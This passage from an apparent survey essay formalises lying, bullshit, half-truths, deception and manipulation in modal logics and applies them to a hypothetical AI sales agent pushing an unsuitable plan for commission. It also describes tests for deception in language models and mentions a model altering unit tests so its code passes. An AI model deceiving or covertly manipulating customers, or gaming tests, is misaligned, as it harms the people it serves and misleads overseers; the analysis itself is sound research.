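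Another response is to ask about belief and reality together. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gives a model one short text stating, in random order, what colour Anna thinks a cup is and what colour it really is. The model must then complete both "Anna thinks the cup is …" and "In fact the cup is …". It fails the first if it always gives the true colour, and the second if it always gives the believed colour. A harder version adds a second person, who knows the real colour, and asks what this person thinks the first person believes. The correct answer is the false colour, and a model that gives the real one has mixed up whose belief the question is about. A sales agent faces the same two-level question when it has to report what a human supervisor thinks j believes about the plan.

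## Defining lies and deception

In the first sales model, agent i knew that the plan was wrong for j and that j believed otherwise, but the model didn't show whether i had caused j's mistake. To call i a liar, we also have to record what i told j and what i wanted j to believe. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) represents these with operators for belief, intention and communication. The belief operator follows KD45. Iᵢ p means that i intends p, and Cᵢⱼ p means that i communicates p to j, verbally or otherwise. The intention and communication operators both satisfy axioms K and D.

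In the table, s is still "the premium plan suits j", and e is "i earns a commission on the sale".

| Act | Formula | In the sales case |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Cᵢⱼ s ∧ Bᵢ ¬s ∧ Iᵢ Bⱼ s | i says that the plan suits j, believes that it doesn't, and wants j to believe that it does |
| Bullshit | Cᵢⱼ s ∧ ¬Bᵢ s ∧ ¬Bᵢ ¬s | i says that the plan suits j but has no belief either way |
| Withholding information | ¬Cᵢⱼ e ∧ Bᵢ e ∧ Iᵢ ¬Bⱼ e | i believes that it earns a commission, doesn't say so, and wants j not to believe it |

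"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. A financial consultant who is paid by the hour may recommend shares without knowing or caring whether they are a good buy. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product also wants the customer to believe the praise. Sakama and colleagues call this intentional bullshit and define it by adding the condition Iᵢ Bⱼ s, which means that speaker i intends hearer j to believe s.

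A half-truth is a true statement that the speaker expects to mislead. Suppose i tells j that most customers choose the premium plan (n), which is true. This is a half-truth if four conditions hold.

1. i says n, believes it, and wants j to believe it: Cᵢⱼ n ∧ Bᵢ n ∧ Iᵢ Bⱼ n.
2. i thinks that j takes n to imply that the plan is suitable, and doesn't think that j believes this already: Bᵢ Bⱼ(n → s) ∧ ¬Bᵢ Bⱼ s.
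3. i believes that the plan is unsuitable and doesn't say so: Bᵢ ¬s ∧ ¬Cᵢⱼ ¬s.
4. i wants j to believe that the plan is suitable: Iᵢ Bⱼ s.

The definition of a lie doesn't require s to be false. If i has misread the usage data and the plan happens to be perfect for j, i has still lied. According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, philosophers widely accept that a liar asserts something it disbelieves, but they dispute whether the statement must be false and whether the liar must intend to deceive.

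Even the formula's intention condition is too specific for some lies. Suppose a crime boss knows that one of the gang is an undercover agent and tells that agent, "There are no informants here." The boss can't expect the agent to believe this, only to believe that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues therefore define a second kind of lie, which replaces Iᵢ Bⱼ s with Iᵢ Bⱼ Bᵢ s.

The definitions imply that if i says s and wants j to believe it, i must be sincere (i believes s), lying (i believes ¬s) or bullshitting (i believes neither). They also imply that an agent who lies by saying s withholds ¬s, because an agent that communicates s does not communicate ¬s, by axiom D, and an agent that intends j to believe s also intends j not to believe ¬s. So a company can't defend a lie about the plan by arguing that its only duty was to disclose.

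Other theorems result from the simplicity of the logic. Because C satisfies axiom K, anyone who says something also says everything that follows from it. If i states the monthly price, the length of the contract and the set-up fee, it has communicated the £770 total and can't be withholding it, even if j never does the sum. Because agents in KD45 always know what they believe, nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs. This seems wrong for language models, whose reports of being "90% confident" are among the statements we would most expect to be bullshit.

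Sakama and colleagues also rank these acts. An agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, as long as the milder act achieves its purpose. They compare this to a lawyer who presents only the favourable facts but won't lie. The ranking measures how far the agent's words depart from its beliefs, not how much harm they do. It would be a poor rule to build into a sales agent, because a customer who buys the wrong plan after hearing a half-truth loses as much money as one who was lied to, and may find it harder to prove that anything improper happened.

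### Successful deception

A lie doesn't have to be believed, but deception must succeed. Sakama and colleagues write p ⇒ q for "q is a consequence of p", which requires both p and q to be true. They define deception by lying as "i lies to j about s" ⇒ Bⱼ s, and give similar formulas for intentional bullshit, withholding and half-truths.

The arrow is needed because of cases like one in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016). An estate agent dresses like an experienced professional to make a customer falsely believe that the agent is an expert. The customer does believe this, but only because a friend said so, so the agent hasn't deceived the customer. An earlier definition by Barry O'Neill, Iᵢ Bⱼ s ∧ Bᵢ ¬s ∧ Bⱼ s, wrongly counts this as deception because it doesn't mention anything i does.

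Heidenreich compared published definitions with conditions drawn from philosophy. For deception, the speaker must disbelieve the proposition, address someone, intend to deceive, provide some evidence and succeed. A definition also shouldn't require a statement, since people can deceive in other ways, such as by how they dress. None of the reviewed definitions of deception was fully correct. Georg Meggle's met all five conditions but covered only deception by communication. For lying, an earlier version of Sakama and colleagues' definition met every condition. Their 2014 account of deception adds the causal link but still doesn't require j's resulting belief to be false. If i lies about a plan that turns out to suit j, the formula counts j as deceived.

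Leturc and Bonnet define a "credible lie" without using a communication operator. Agent i believes ¬s (Bᵢ ¬s) and deliberately brings it about that j believes s and doesn't know that i believes ¬s. This covers rumours and staged evidence as well as statements. But a deliberate effect always occurs, so a credible lie can't fail, and the formula describes a kind of successful deception more than lying.

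### What a lie does to the listener

Dynamic logics treat a lie as an operation that changes the model. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, distinguishes announcements by what the speaker believes, without reference to intention. If i announces s, the announcement is truthful if i believes s, a lie if i believes ¬s, and a bluff if i believes neither. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, simplify further by making the speaker an outside observer rather than an agent in the model.

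Suppose there are two worlds. At u₁, the plan suits j and i believes that it does. At u₂, the actual world, the plan doesn't suit j and i believes that it doesn't. When i says "the plan suits you", a listener who takes i to be sincere deletes every belief arrow that leads to a world where i doesn't believe the plan suits j. The speaker's arrows stay the same.

| j before the lie | j's arrows before | j's arrows after | Result |
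|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | u₁, u₂ | u₁ | j believes s |
| already believes ¬s | u₂ | none | j believes everything |

In the first row the lie succeeds, because Bⱼ s and Bᵢ ¬s are both true at u₂ after the update. The update would have been the same if i had been truthful, so an auditor can't tell from j's reaction whether i lied.

In the second row, the only arrow disappears, perhaps because j has read an independent review. With no arrows left, j believes every statement, including both s and ¬s, just as contradictory orders from a regulator and an employer made everything obligatory.

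*Dynamics of lying* (van Ditmarsch, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of listener. A credulous listener follows the rule above even when this makes its beliefs contradictory. A sceptical listener accepts an announcement only if it is consistent with its current beliefs, so j keeps the arrow to u₂ and still believes ¬s. A belief-revising listener always accepts the announcement and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it. This requires ranking worlds by plausibility. If j considers u₂ more plausible than u₁ without excluding u₁, then after the lie j believes the actual world is u₁, the most plausible world where i believes s.

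None of these is a good general model of a customer. A belief-revising listener trusts whoever spoke last. In the film *The Invention of Lying*, for example, a bank clerk whose screen shows a balance of $300 hands over $800 because the customer says it's there. A sceptical listener never changes its mind, however good the speaker's record. The modeller can sometimes avoid the problem by adding a world u₃, where the plan is unsuitable but i sincerely thinks it is suitable. If j's arrows lead to u₂ and u₃ before the lie, only the arrow to u₃ remains afterwards. j then still believes ¬s, and concludes that i has made an honest mistake.

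Telling a lie can make it true. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each secretly receive a natural number and know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

1. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number.
2. Bill lies and says that he knows hers.
3. Anne had thought that Bill held 1 or 3. If he held 1, her first remark would have told him that she didn't hold 0, so he would know her number. She therefore concludes that he has 1 and says that she knows his number, which is an honest mistake.
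4. Bill had thought that Anne held 2 or 4. If she held 4, she would have found his claim impossible. So he learns that she has 2, and what he said in step 2 is now true.

*True lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies such interactions more generally, including announcements repeated many times. An audit should therefore evaluate each statement in the model as it stood when the agent spoke.

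### The Wall

Whether a lie is wrong is a separate question. Benjamin Constant argued in 1796 that a murderer who asks where a victim is hiding has no right to the truth. Immanuel Kant replied in 1797 that honesty has no exceptions, and that a liar is responsible for any harm the lie causes. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that applies Constant's view, Kant's view and consequentialism to a speaker's choices. The paper classifies utterances by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true.

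| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

Their example is a slightly simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939). During the Spanish Civil War, Falangist soldiers ask the anarchist Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is an objective lie. Pressed again, he says that Ramon is in the cemetery. Ramon happens to be there, so this erroneous lie leads to Ramon's death.

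The program uses answer set programming, in which a solver finds every set of conclusions that satisfies a list of rules. It has one list of facts for what Pablo believes and another for the real situation, and it applies the same causal rules to both. If the Falangists find a location credible, they search it and kill Ramon if he is there. If he isn't, they harm Pablo, unless he escaped while they were searching Madrid. They also harm Pablo if he stays silent or gives an answer they don't believe. A killing has a utility of −4 and a harm has a utility of −3. Pablo thinks the Falangists would believe "Madrid", but in fact they wouldn't.

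| Pablo's answer | What he expects | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Family's house | Ramon dies (−4) | They find nobody and harm Pablo (−3) |
| Cemetery | They find nobody and harm Pablo (−3) | Ramon dies (−4) |
| Madrid | Pablo escapes during the search (0) | They don't believe it and harm Pablo (−3) |
| Silence | They harm Pablo (−3) | They harm Pablo (−3) |

Icard and colleagues use "principialism" for Constant's view that honesty is a duty with exceptions. They test two versions of the exception and two versions of consequentialism.

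| Theory | Test | "Madrid" | "Cemetery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | Never lie, and never enable a killing | forbidden | forbidden |
| Principialism 1 | A lie is excused if the listener is a murderer | permitted | permitted |
| Principialism 2 | A lie is excused if Pablo expects the truth to do more harm | permitted | permitted |
| Consequentialism 1 | Choose the best expected total | permitted, with the escape | forbidden |
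| Consequentialism 2 | Choose the best actual total | permitted | forbidden |

Some of these verdicts are less striking than they look. When Icard and colleagues compare the four types of utterance by hand, deontologism forbids all of them, because Pablo expects an honest answer to get Ramon killed. That comparison assumes that he must answer, but in the program he can stay silent, which breaks neither rule. Consequentialism 2 permits the honest answer as well as "Madrid", because the soldiers would have searched an empty house.

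The verdict also depends on the utilities assigned. Principialism 2 excuses "cemetery" only because −3 is better than −4. If a harm counted as −5, Pablo would have no excuse for that lie. Because the program adds utilities, two harms already count as worse than one death.

Icard and colleagues then change one parameter at a time to make the theories diverge. In the first variant, the Falangists actually find "Madrid" credible, so Pablo can escape. Both versions of principialism still permit both lies, while consequentialism 1 permits only "Madrid". However, consequentialism 1 depends on Pablo's beliefs, which this change doesn't affect, and it already preferred "Madrid" in the original story. The change only improves the actual outcome, from −3 to 0.

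In the second variant, the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's who isn't a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. Pablo lies and says "cemetery". Principialism 1 now forbids the lie, because the program no longer lists the questioner as a murderer, while principialism 2 still permits it, because honesty would do more harm. Deontologism forbids lying in both variants. The difference between the two readings of Constant depends on treating "murderer" as a fixed trait. If a present intention to kill is enough to lose the right to the truth, the friend loses it too, and the two readings agree again.

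The program can't represent a speaker who has no belief either way. It treats anything missing from Pablo's list of beliefs as disbelieved, so it classifies bullshit as a lie. If agent i praised a plan without having looked at agent j's data, the program would label the statement dishonest, just as if i knew the plan was wrong. The program also doesn't represent an intention to deceive. It only compares what the speaker says with what the speaker believes, so it classifies a joke as a lie and a half-truth as honest. Icard and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that richer cases need a modal treatment.

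### Mental states or effects

Pablo's beliefs are easy to list because he is a character in a story, but no such list exists for a language model. Researchers disagree about whether a definition of deception should require such a list, and some avoid the question. Starace and colleagues report that 39% of the 18 papers they reviewed on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

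Mentalist definitions, like those of Sakama and colleagues, require the deceiver to have certain beliefs and intentions. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) try to measure such beliefs and intentions from a model's answers. They define deception as a deliberate attempt to give someone a belief that the model considers false. For example, they imagine asking a model several times which company made the first commercial microprocessor (Intel), and then asking again as a loyal customer of Intel's rival AMD.

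| Pattern | Plain question | AMD customer's question | Intention score | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Intel | Intel | low | low |
| Hallucination | AMD | AMD | high | low |
| Guessing | varies | varies | low | high |
| Deception | Intel | AMD | high | high |

The test uses invented people to avoid facts that a model might have memorised. The prompt lists who can contact whom, and the model must say whether one person can reach another through the chain. The prompt contains no reason to deceive. The intention score is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" to its accuracy on equally hard questions whose answer is "no". A model with no hidden preference should score about zero. The behaviour score is the probability that the model gets a hard question wrong but gets a simpler question about the same facts right in the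 same conversation. Wu and colleagues also ask every question in a logically reversed form to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models. For most of them, the intention and behaviour scores rose together as the questions got harder, and more capable models didn't always score lower. Wu and colleagues say neither score is enough alone, since a high intention score may reflect a consistent mistake and a high behaviour score may reflect guessing. They treat high scores on both as strong evidence of deception. This seems hasty, because a model that loses track of long chains and assumes that a connection exists would be wrong in a consistent direction on hard questions and right on easy ones. It would score high on both measures without trying to make anyone believe anything.

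Functional definitions are based on effects instead. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from biologists' work on animal signals. A signal from i to j is deceptive if three conditions hold.

1. What j does in response benefits i, or could benefit it.
2. j's response is rational, given what j now believes.
3. j's belief conflicts with what i believes.

As Chen and colleagues say, this definition doesn't presuppose intentions, but its third condition still refers to i's beliefs. The behavioural test for belief was inconclusive for the commission-driven agent that recommends the premium plan whatever we tell it, so this definition is inconclusive for that agent too. An auditor could instead check whether j's belief conflicts with the data that i had. That would make the definition properly functional, but it would also include some honest mistakes.

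To separate deception from hallucination, Chen and colleagues look for three signs: the false signal becomes more likely when the sender gains more from it, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. A regulator could test for the first sign by running i on the same customers with the commission set at £0, £20 and £100. If i calls the premium plan suitable more often as the commission rises, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

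The two approaches disagree about quite ordinary cases.

| Case | Mentalist definition | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|
| i lies about the plan and j doesn't believe it | A lie, and attempted deception | Not deception, because j doesn't form the belief |
| i lies to spare j's feelings and gains nothing | Deception, if j believes it | Not deception, because i doesn't benefit |
| Training on sales has taught i to say whatever sells, and i has no identifiable belief about the plan | No verdict | Deception, if we compare j's belief with i's data |
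| i quotes an out-of-date price once, believing it, and j buys | An honest mistake | A mistake, unless it recurs and pays |

The case in the third row is the main reason to use a functional definition for language models. Training can reward a misleading pattern without giving the model anything we could confidently call an intention, and customers lose money either way. Functional definitions also cover omissions and literally true statements. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment by Dogra and colleagues in which language models used careful, accurate phrasing to shift how people would interpret legislation, which a check for false sentences would miss.

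The functional approach also has trouble defining "benefit". Agent i earns a commission by stipulation, but it isn't obvious what a language model gains from a sale. Chen and colleagues count positive evaluations and continued use as benefits. They allow the receiver to be an automatic grader, so on their account a model that alters unit tests to make its code pass is deceiving. This is bad behaviour, but calling it deception stretches the second and third conditions a long way, because unit tests have no beliefs.

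The functional definition is probably the better starting point for monitoring a deployed sales agent, because a company can test for it by varying the commission and checking what customers come to believe. However, it misses lies that fail to deceive, which also deserve attention because an agent that lies unconvincingly now may lie more convincingly after its next update.

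## Defining manipulation

A lie works by changing what customer j believes, while manipulation is more about what j does. Agent i could manipulate j without saying anything false, by charming j or making j feel guilty for hesitating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists both among ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, along with exaggeration, nagging, peer pressure and threatening to sulk. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion, but they haven't agreed on what the tactics have in common.

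Leturc and Bonnet define manipulation as deliberately using another agent as an instrument while making sure to conceal this. Concealment is central to their account, and they quote the political theorist Robert Goodin, who observed that when we tell people they are being manipulated, we think we are telling them something new. Leturc and Bonnet's logic, KBE, expresses the definition with operators for knowledge, belief and two kinds of action.

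### The four operators

| Operator | Meaning | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Kᵢ p | i knows that p | S4.2 |
| Bᵢ p | i believes that p | KD45 |
| Eᵢ p | i's actions lead to p, possibly as a side effect | S5 |
| Eᵈᵢ p | i deliberately brings it about that p | the axioms below |

*Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), which presents the same logic, avoids S5 for knowledge because the logic should also cover human agents.

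K, B and E use arrows between worlds. The deliberate-effect operator Eᵈ, like other bringing-it-about operators, uses lists of sets of worlds. Eᵈᵢ p is true at w if the set of all worlds where p holds is on i's list at w. Logicians call the function that supplies these lists a neighbourhood function.

Leturc and Bonnet put five restrictions on these lists, each matching an axiom.

| Axiom | Meaning | Condition on i's list at w |
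|---|---|---|
| Eᵈᵢ p → Eᵢ p | Deliberate effects are results of i's actions | Every set on it contains all the worlds that the Eᵢ arrows from w reach |
| (Eᵈᵢ p ∧ Eᵈᵢ q) → Eᵈᵢ(p ∧ q) | Deliberate effects add up | If two sets are on it, so is their overlap |
| ¬Eᵈᵢ ⊤ | Nobody deliberately brings about a logical truth | The set of all worlds is not on it |
| Eᵈᵢ p → Kᵢ Eᵈᵢ p | i knows what it is deliberately doing | Every set on it is also on i's list at each world that i cannot rule out |
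| ¬Eᵈᵢ p → Kᵢ ¬Eᵈᵢ p | i knows what it is not deliberately doing | Every set missing from it is also missing at each of those worlds |

The converse of the second axiom doesn't hold. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake doesn't deliberately eat the hazelnuts and the dough as separate acts. Also, any statement p is equivalent to p ∧ ⊤, so if deliberate effects could be split into their parts, ⊤ would be a deliberate effect whenever p was, which the third axiom forbids.

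Leturc and Bonnet prove that KBE is sound and complete. The axioms also imply that i knows that each of its deliberate effects has come about:

1. If Eᵈᵢ p is true, then Kᵢ Eᵈᵢ p is true, by the fourth axiom.
2. Eᵈᵢ p implies Eᵢ p, which implies p. This is a theorem, so i knows it.
3. Therefore i knows p.

The requirement that an effect be deliberate is hard to meet for a sales agent that relies on average response rates. Suppose i sends a slanted message to ten thousand customers and expects one in five to buy. If i can't tell which customers will fall for it, then no particular purchase is a deliberate effect and i hasn't manipulated any particular customer, a conclusion that a regulator is unlikely to accept.

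### Eight forms of manipulation

Leturc and Bonnet classify manipulation of an agent j by an agent i in three ways. It is constructive if i gets j to do something and destructive if i keeps j from doing something. It is strong if the formula concerns j's deliberate effects (Eᵈⱼ) and soft if it concerns anything j's actions lead to (Eⱼ). The third distinction is whether i keeps j from knowing about the influence or from believing that it exists.

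| Form | What i brings about | What j does not know | What j does not believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive, soft | Eⱼ p | Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ p | Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ p |
| Constructive, strong | Eᵈⱼ p | Eᵈᵢ Eᵈⱼ p | Eᵈᵢ Eᵈⱼ p |
| Destructive, soft | ¬Eⱼ p | Eᵈᵢ ¬Eⱼ p | Eᵈᵢ ¬Eⱼ p |
| Destructive, strong | ¬Eᵈⱼ p | Eᵈᵢ ¬Eᵈⱼ p | Eᵈᵢ ¬Eᵈⱼ p |

Each row gives two forms, depending on which of the last two columns applies. The full formula for soft constructive manipulation hidden from j's knowledge is

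Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼ p ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ p ∧ q), for at least one statement q in a finite set Σ.

Here q stands for anything else that i deliberately brings about in the same act, or ⊤ if there is nothing else. Σ contains the statements that the agents can reason about.

If i uses a pre-ticked box to renew j's contract, j's click renews it without j having decided to, so the manipulation is soft. If i gets j to choose the premium plan, the manipulation is strong. Leturc and Bonnet's example of destructive manipulation is the eclipse attack, in which a hacker cuts a computer off from the rest of a network without the computer detecting it. A sales agent that hides the cancellation page does something similar.

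The labels "soft" and "strong" are a little misleading for destructive manipulation. Because Eᵈⱼ p implies Eⱼ p, ¬Eⱼ p implies ¬Eᵈⱼ p. So the soft form requires that j's actions not lead to p at all, while the strong form requires only that j not bring p about deliberately. It is also harder to keep someone from believing something than to keep them from knowing it. A suspicious customer may correctly believe that i is steering them without being in a position to know it.

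Leturc and Bonnet define the neighbouring concepts with the same operators. (The optional q is left out here.)

| Concept | Formula | In the sales case |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Eᵈᵢ Bⱼ p | i gets j to believe that the plan is good |
| Source concealment | Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼ p ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Bⱼ p) | i does this through anonymous reviews |
| Coercion | Eᵈᵢ(Eᵈⱼ p ∧ Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eᵈⱼ p) | i gets j to buy, and makes sure that j knows i is doing so |

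Persuasion here covers any deliberate change of belief, whether by good or bad arguments. If i makes j believe that the plan is good, i's actions also ensure that j doesn't believe that anyone else knows it to be bad, because j's beliefs are consistent and j believes that only truths can be known. Real customers can have inconsistent beliefs, so they may believe both i and a consumer magazine that calls the plan bad.

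### Who acts through another acts himself

KBE can prove a version of the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, "who acts through another acts himself". If i deliberately gets j to bring about p, then i's own actions lead to p:

(Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ p ∨ Eᵈᵢ Eᵈⱼ p) → Eᵢ p

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ p → Eᵢ Eⱼ p | Deliberate effects are results of i's actions |
| 2 | Eⱼ p → p | Axiom T for Eⱼ |
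| 3 | Eᵢ(Eⱼ p → p) | Step 2 is a theorem, so Eᵢ can be placed before it |
| 4 | Eᵢ Eⱼ p → Eᵢ p | Step 3 and axiom K for Eᵢ |
| 5 | Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ p → Eᵢ p | Steps 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Eᵈᵢ Eᵈⱼ p → Eᵢ p | The same argument, since Eᵈⱼ p also implies p |

Leturc and Bonnet conclude that a manipulator bears some responsibility for illegal acts that the victim carries out. The theorem supports only part of this. Its conclusion contains Eᵢ, not Eᵈᵢ, so p is a consequence of i's actions but could be accidental. If i talks j into buying a plan and the payments push j into debt, the debt may count as a consequence just as the sale does. Lorini and Sartor (2015), in *Influence and Responsibility*, define a narrower notion for legal purposes. An agent has influence-based responsibility if it causes another agent to commit a violation, which is close to the law's idea of an accomplice. This seems the better basis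 for blame because it requires a violation.

### A seller and a customer

Leturc and Bonnet apply KBE to an online shop, where i is the seller and j the customer. The seller tells j that j can trust it on quality, won't find anything better, and is free to check. Telling people they are free to choose is a known sales technique that makes them more likely to comply. Let t stand for "j trusts i about the product" and m for "j buys it".

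| World | What happens | t | m | Kⱼ and Bⱼ arrows to | Eⱼ arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | i builds trust in order to make j buy | true | true | w, v | w, v, u |
| v | j trusts i and buys, but i isn't deliberately influencing the purchase | true | true | w, v | w, v, u |
| u | j buys without trusting i, and knows that i meant to make j buy | false | true | u | w, v, u |
| a | j neither trusts i nor buys | false | false | a | a |

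All of i's own K, B and E arrows lead from each world back to itself. The lists of deliberate effects are as follows.

| World | i's list | j's list |
|---|---|---|
| w | {w,v}, {w,v,u}, {w,u,a}, {w,v,a}, {w}, {w,a}, {w,u} | {w,v,u} |
| v | {v}, {w,v} | {w,v,u} |
| u | {u}, {w,v,u} | {w,v,u} |
| a | {w,a} | {w,a} |

Four of the sets on i's list at w correspond to i's plans. In {w,v}, j trusts i, and in {w,v,u}, j's actions lead to a purchase. In {w,u,a}, "if i deliberately builds trust, then i deliberately gets j to buy" is true, and in {w,v,a}, j doesn't know what i is doing. The other three sets are intersections of these four, which the second axiom requires the list to include.

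To check for manipulation at w, we work outwards from m.

| Step | Formula | True at | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eⱼ m | w, v, u | From these worlds, Eⱼ arrows reach only worlds where j buys |
| 2 | Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m | w, u | {w,v,u} is on i's list at w and u only |
| 3 | Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m | u | At w, j cannot rule out v, where step 2 is false |
| 4 | ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m | w, v, a | The worlds not in step 3 |
| 5 | Eⱼ m ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m | w, v | The overlap of steps 1 and 4 |
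| 6 | Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼ m ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m) | includes w | {w,v} is on i's list at w |

So the seller manipulates the customer at w. This is soft constructive manipulation, hidden from j's knowledge, with ⊤ as the optional extra.

Leturc and Bonnet check the formula in step 6 only at w, but it is also true at v, because {w,v} is on i's list there too. By their own description, i isn't deliberately influencing the purchase at v, and Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m is false there. But {w,v} is also the set of worlds where j trusts i, and at v the seller deliberately earns that trust. Since Eᵈ depends only on sets of worlds, it can't distinguish "j trusts i" from "j buys without knowing that i is behind it".

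A larger model would separate those two sets, for example by adding a world where j trusts i and doesn't buy. Changing the definition to require Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m and Eᵈᵢ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m as two separate conditions would be safer. Both hold at w, and the first fails at v. However, the new definition would exclude a manipulator whose only deliberate effect is the conjunction of Eⱼ m and ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m, like the person eating the hazelnut cake.

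### When the customer sees through it

Now suppose that j can tell w from v, perhaps after reading an article about sales techniques. The Kⱼ and Bⱼ arrows from w then lead only to w, and those from v lead only to v. Everything else stays the same. Leturc and Bonnet don't discuss this variant.

| | Original model | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m is true at | u | w, u |
| Eⱼ m ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ m is true at | w, v | v |
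| Is that set on i's list at w? | yes, so i manipulates j | no |
| Eᵈⱼ m ∧ Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eᵈⱼ m is true at | u | w, u |
| Is that set on i's list at w? | no | yes, so i coerces j |

Manipulation fails at w, whatever the extra statement q is, because every set on i's list at w contains w and {v} does not. The other forms also fail, because belief and knowledge coincide in this model, Eⱼ m and Eᵈⱼ m are true at the same worlds, and the destructive forms require j not to buy.

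That fits the definition, since the influence is no longer hidden. But the coercion formula is now true, even though nobody has made a threat. The seller is making the same friendly speech as before, and the only change is that the customer understands it.

Changing i's list as well wouldn't solve the problem. Leturc and Bonnet might reply that the modeller should have done so, because a seller who wanted to hide its strategy wouldn't have j's awareness of it as a deliberate effect. But {w,u} is on the list because it is the overlap of {w,v,u}, the plan to make j buy, and {w,u,a}, the plan to use trust for that purpose. Even if the modeller deletes {w,v,a}, the plan to conceal, the second axiom will still put {w,u} on the list.

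Leturc and Bonnet's formula for coercion is too weak because it leaves out pressure. They describe coercion as influence by pressure without concealment, and give the example of a robber with a gun. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition by Allen Wood on which coercion reduces the target's acceptable choices to one. KBE can't express this because it has no operator for what j prefers or for how bad refusal would be. As the formula stands, an honest advertiser who says "we made this advert to get you to buy our phone, and it's working" could count as coercing the buyer.

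### Open manipulation and harmless secrets

Some manipulation is obvious to its target. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and people who are being guilt-tripped often know what the other person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a serious problem for any theory that defines manipulation as hidden influence. In KBE, they can't count as manipulation if the target knows what is going on, and they may count as coercion instead.

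Defenders of the hidden-influence theory sometimes reply that the manipulator's intention is hidden even when the influence isn't, but this reply doesn't fit the teenager's case. Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor lets it be known that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in without being convinced. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition includes both deceiving people and playing on a supposed weakness. It covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why the two belong together.

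Recent work on AI has the same difficulty. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation by language models, defines manipulation as covert but then includes coercion among the ways a model might induce compliance. KBE's formula is probably best read as a definition of covert manipulation only. A company that uses the formula to check a sales agent needs a separate test for messages such as "I'll be so disappointed if you cancel".

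The concealment condition is also too broad. If i gets j to walk into a surprise birthday party, i has deliberately used j's ignorance and hidden the influence, so the formula classes this as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) has a stricter definition, in which the manipulator deliberately circumvents or degrades the target's capacity to reason. KBE has no condition about how j reaches a decision.

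The formula also does not cover cases where i hides only how it influences j. Leturc and Bonnet say that advertising becomes manipulation when the advertiser uses a hidden technique, such as subliminal images. But the formula counts j as manipulated only if j does not know that i is getting j to buy. This excludes viewers who know that adverts make them buy things but do not notice the subliminal image. Covering them would require an operator for the means that i uses.

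When j is an AI agent, such as a shopping assistant, people may also doubt that "hidden" means anything. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) points out that whether an AI agent is "aware" of an attempt to influence it depends on assumptions about AI systems that nobody yet understands well. The logic avoids this problem if Kⱼ p means only that j's data are enough to establish p. An auditor can then ask whether i kept the relevant facts out of those data, without settling whether j is aware of anything.

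### The finite set of statements

A finding that i has not manipulated j depends on Σ, as Leturc and Bonnet acknowledge. Suppose i's only deliberate effect is that j buys, doesn't know why, and pays in instalments. Because a deliberate effect can't be split into parts, the formula is true only if Σ contains a statement that covers the instalments. An auditor who didn't think to include payment methods in Σ will therefore find no manipulation. Ruling out manipulation with certainty requires assuming that no agent considers anything outside Σ.

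A larger Σ causes the opposite problem, which Leturc and Bonnet don't mention. Suppose i deliberately shortens its messages, and in every world of the model where it does this, j misses a detail and buys without realising i's part in it. Let q be "i shortens its messages". Then the set of worlds where q holds and j buys without realising i's part is the same as the set where q holds, which is on i's list. So i counts as manipulating j, although the purchase was a side effect. The Eᵈ operator was meant to exclude side effects, but the optional q allows them. Requiring the two conditions separately, as suggested for world v, also removes this problem.

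### Influence that leaves a choice

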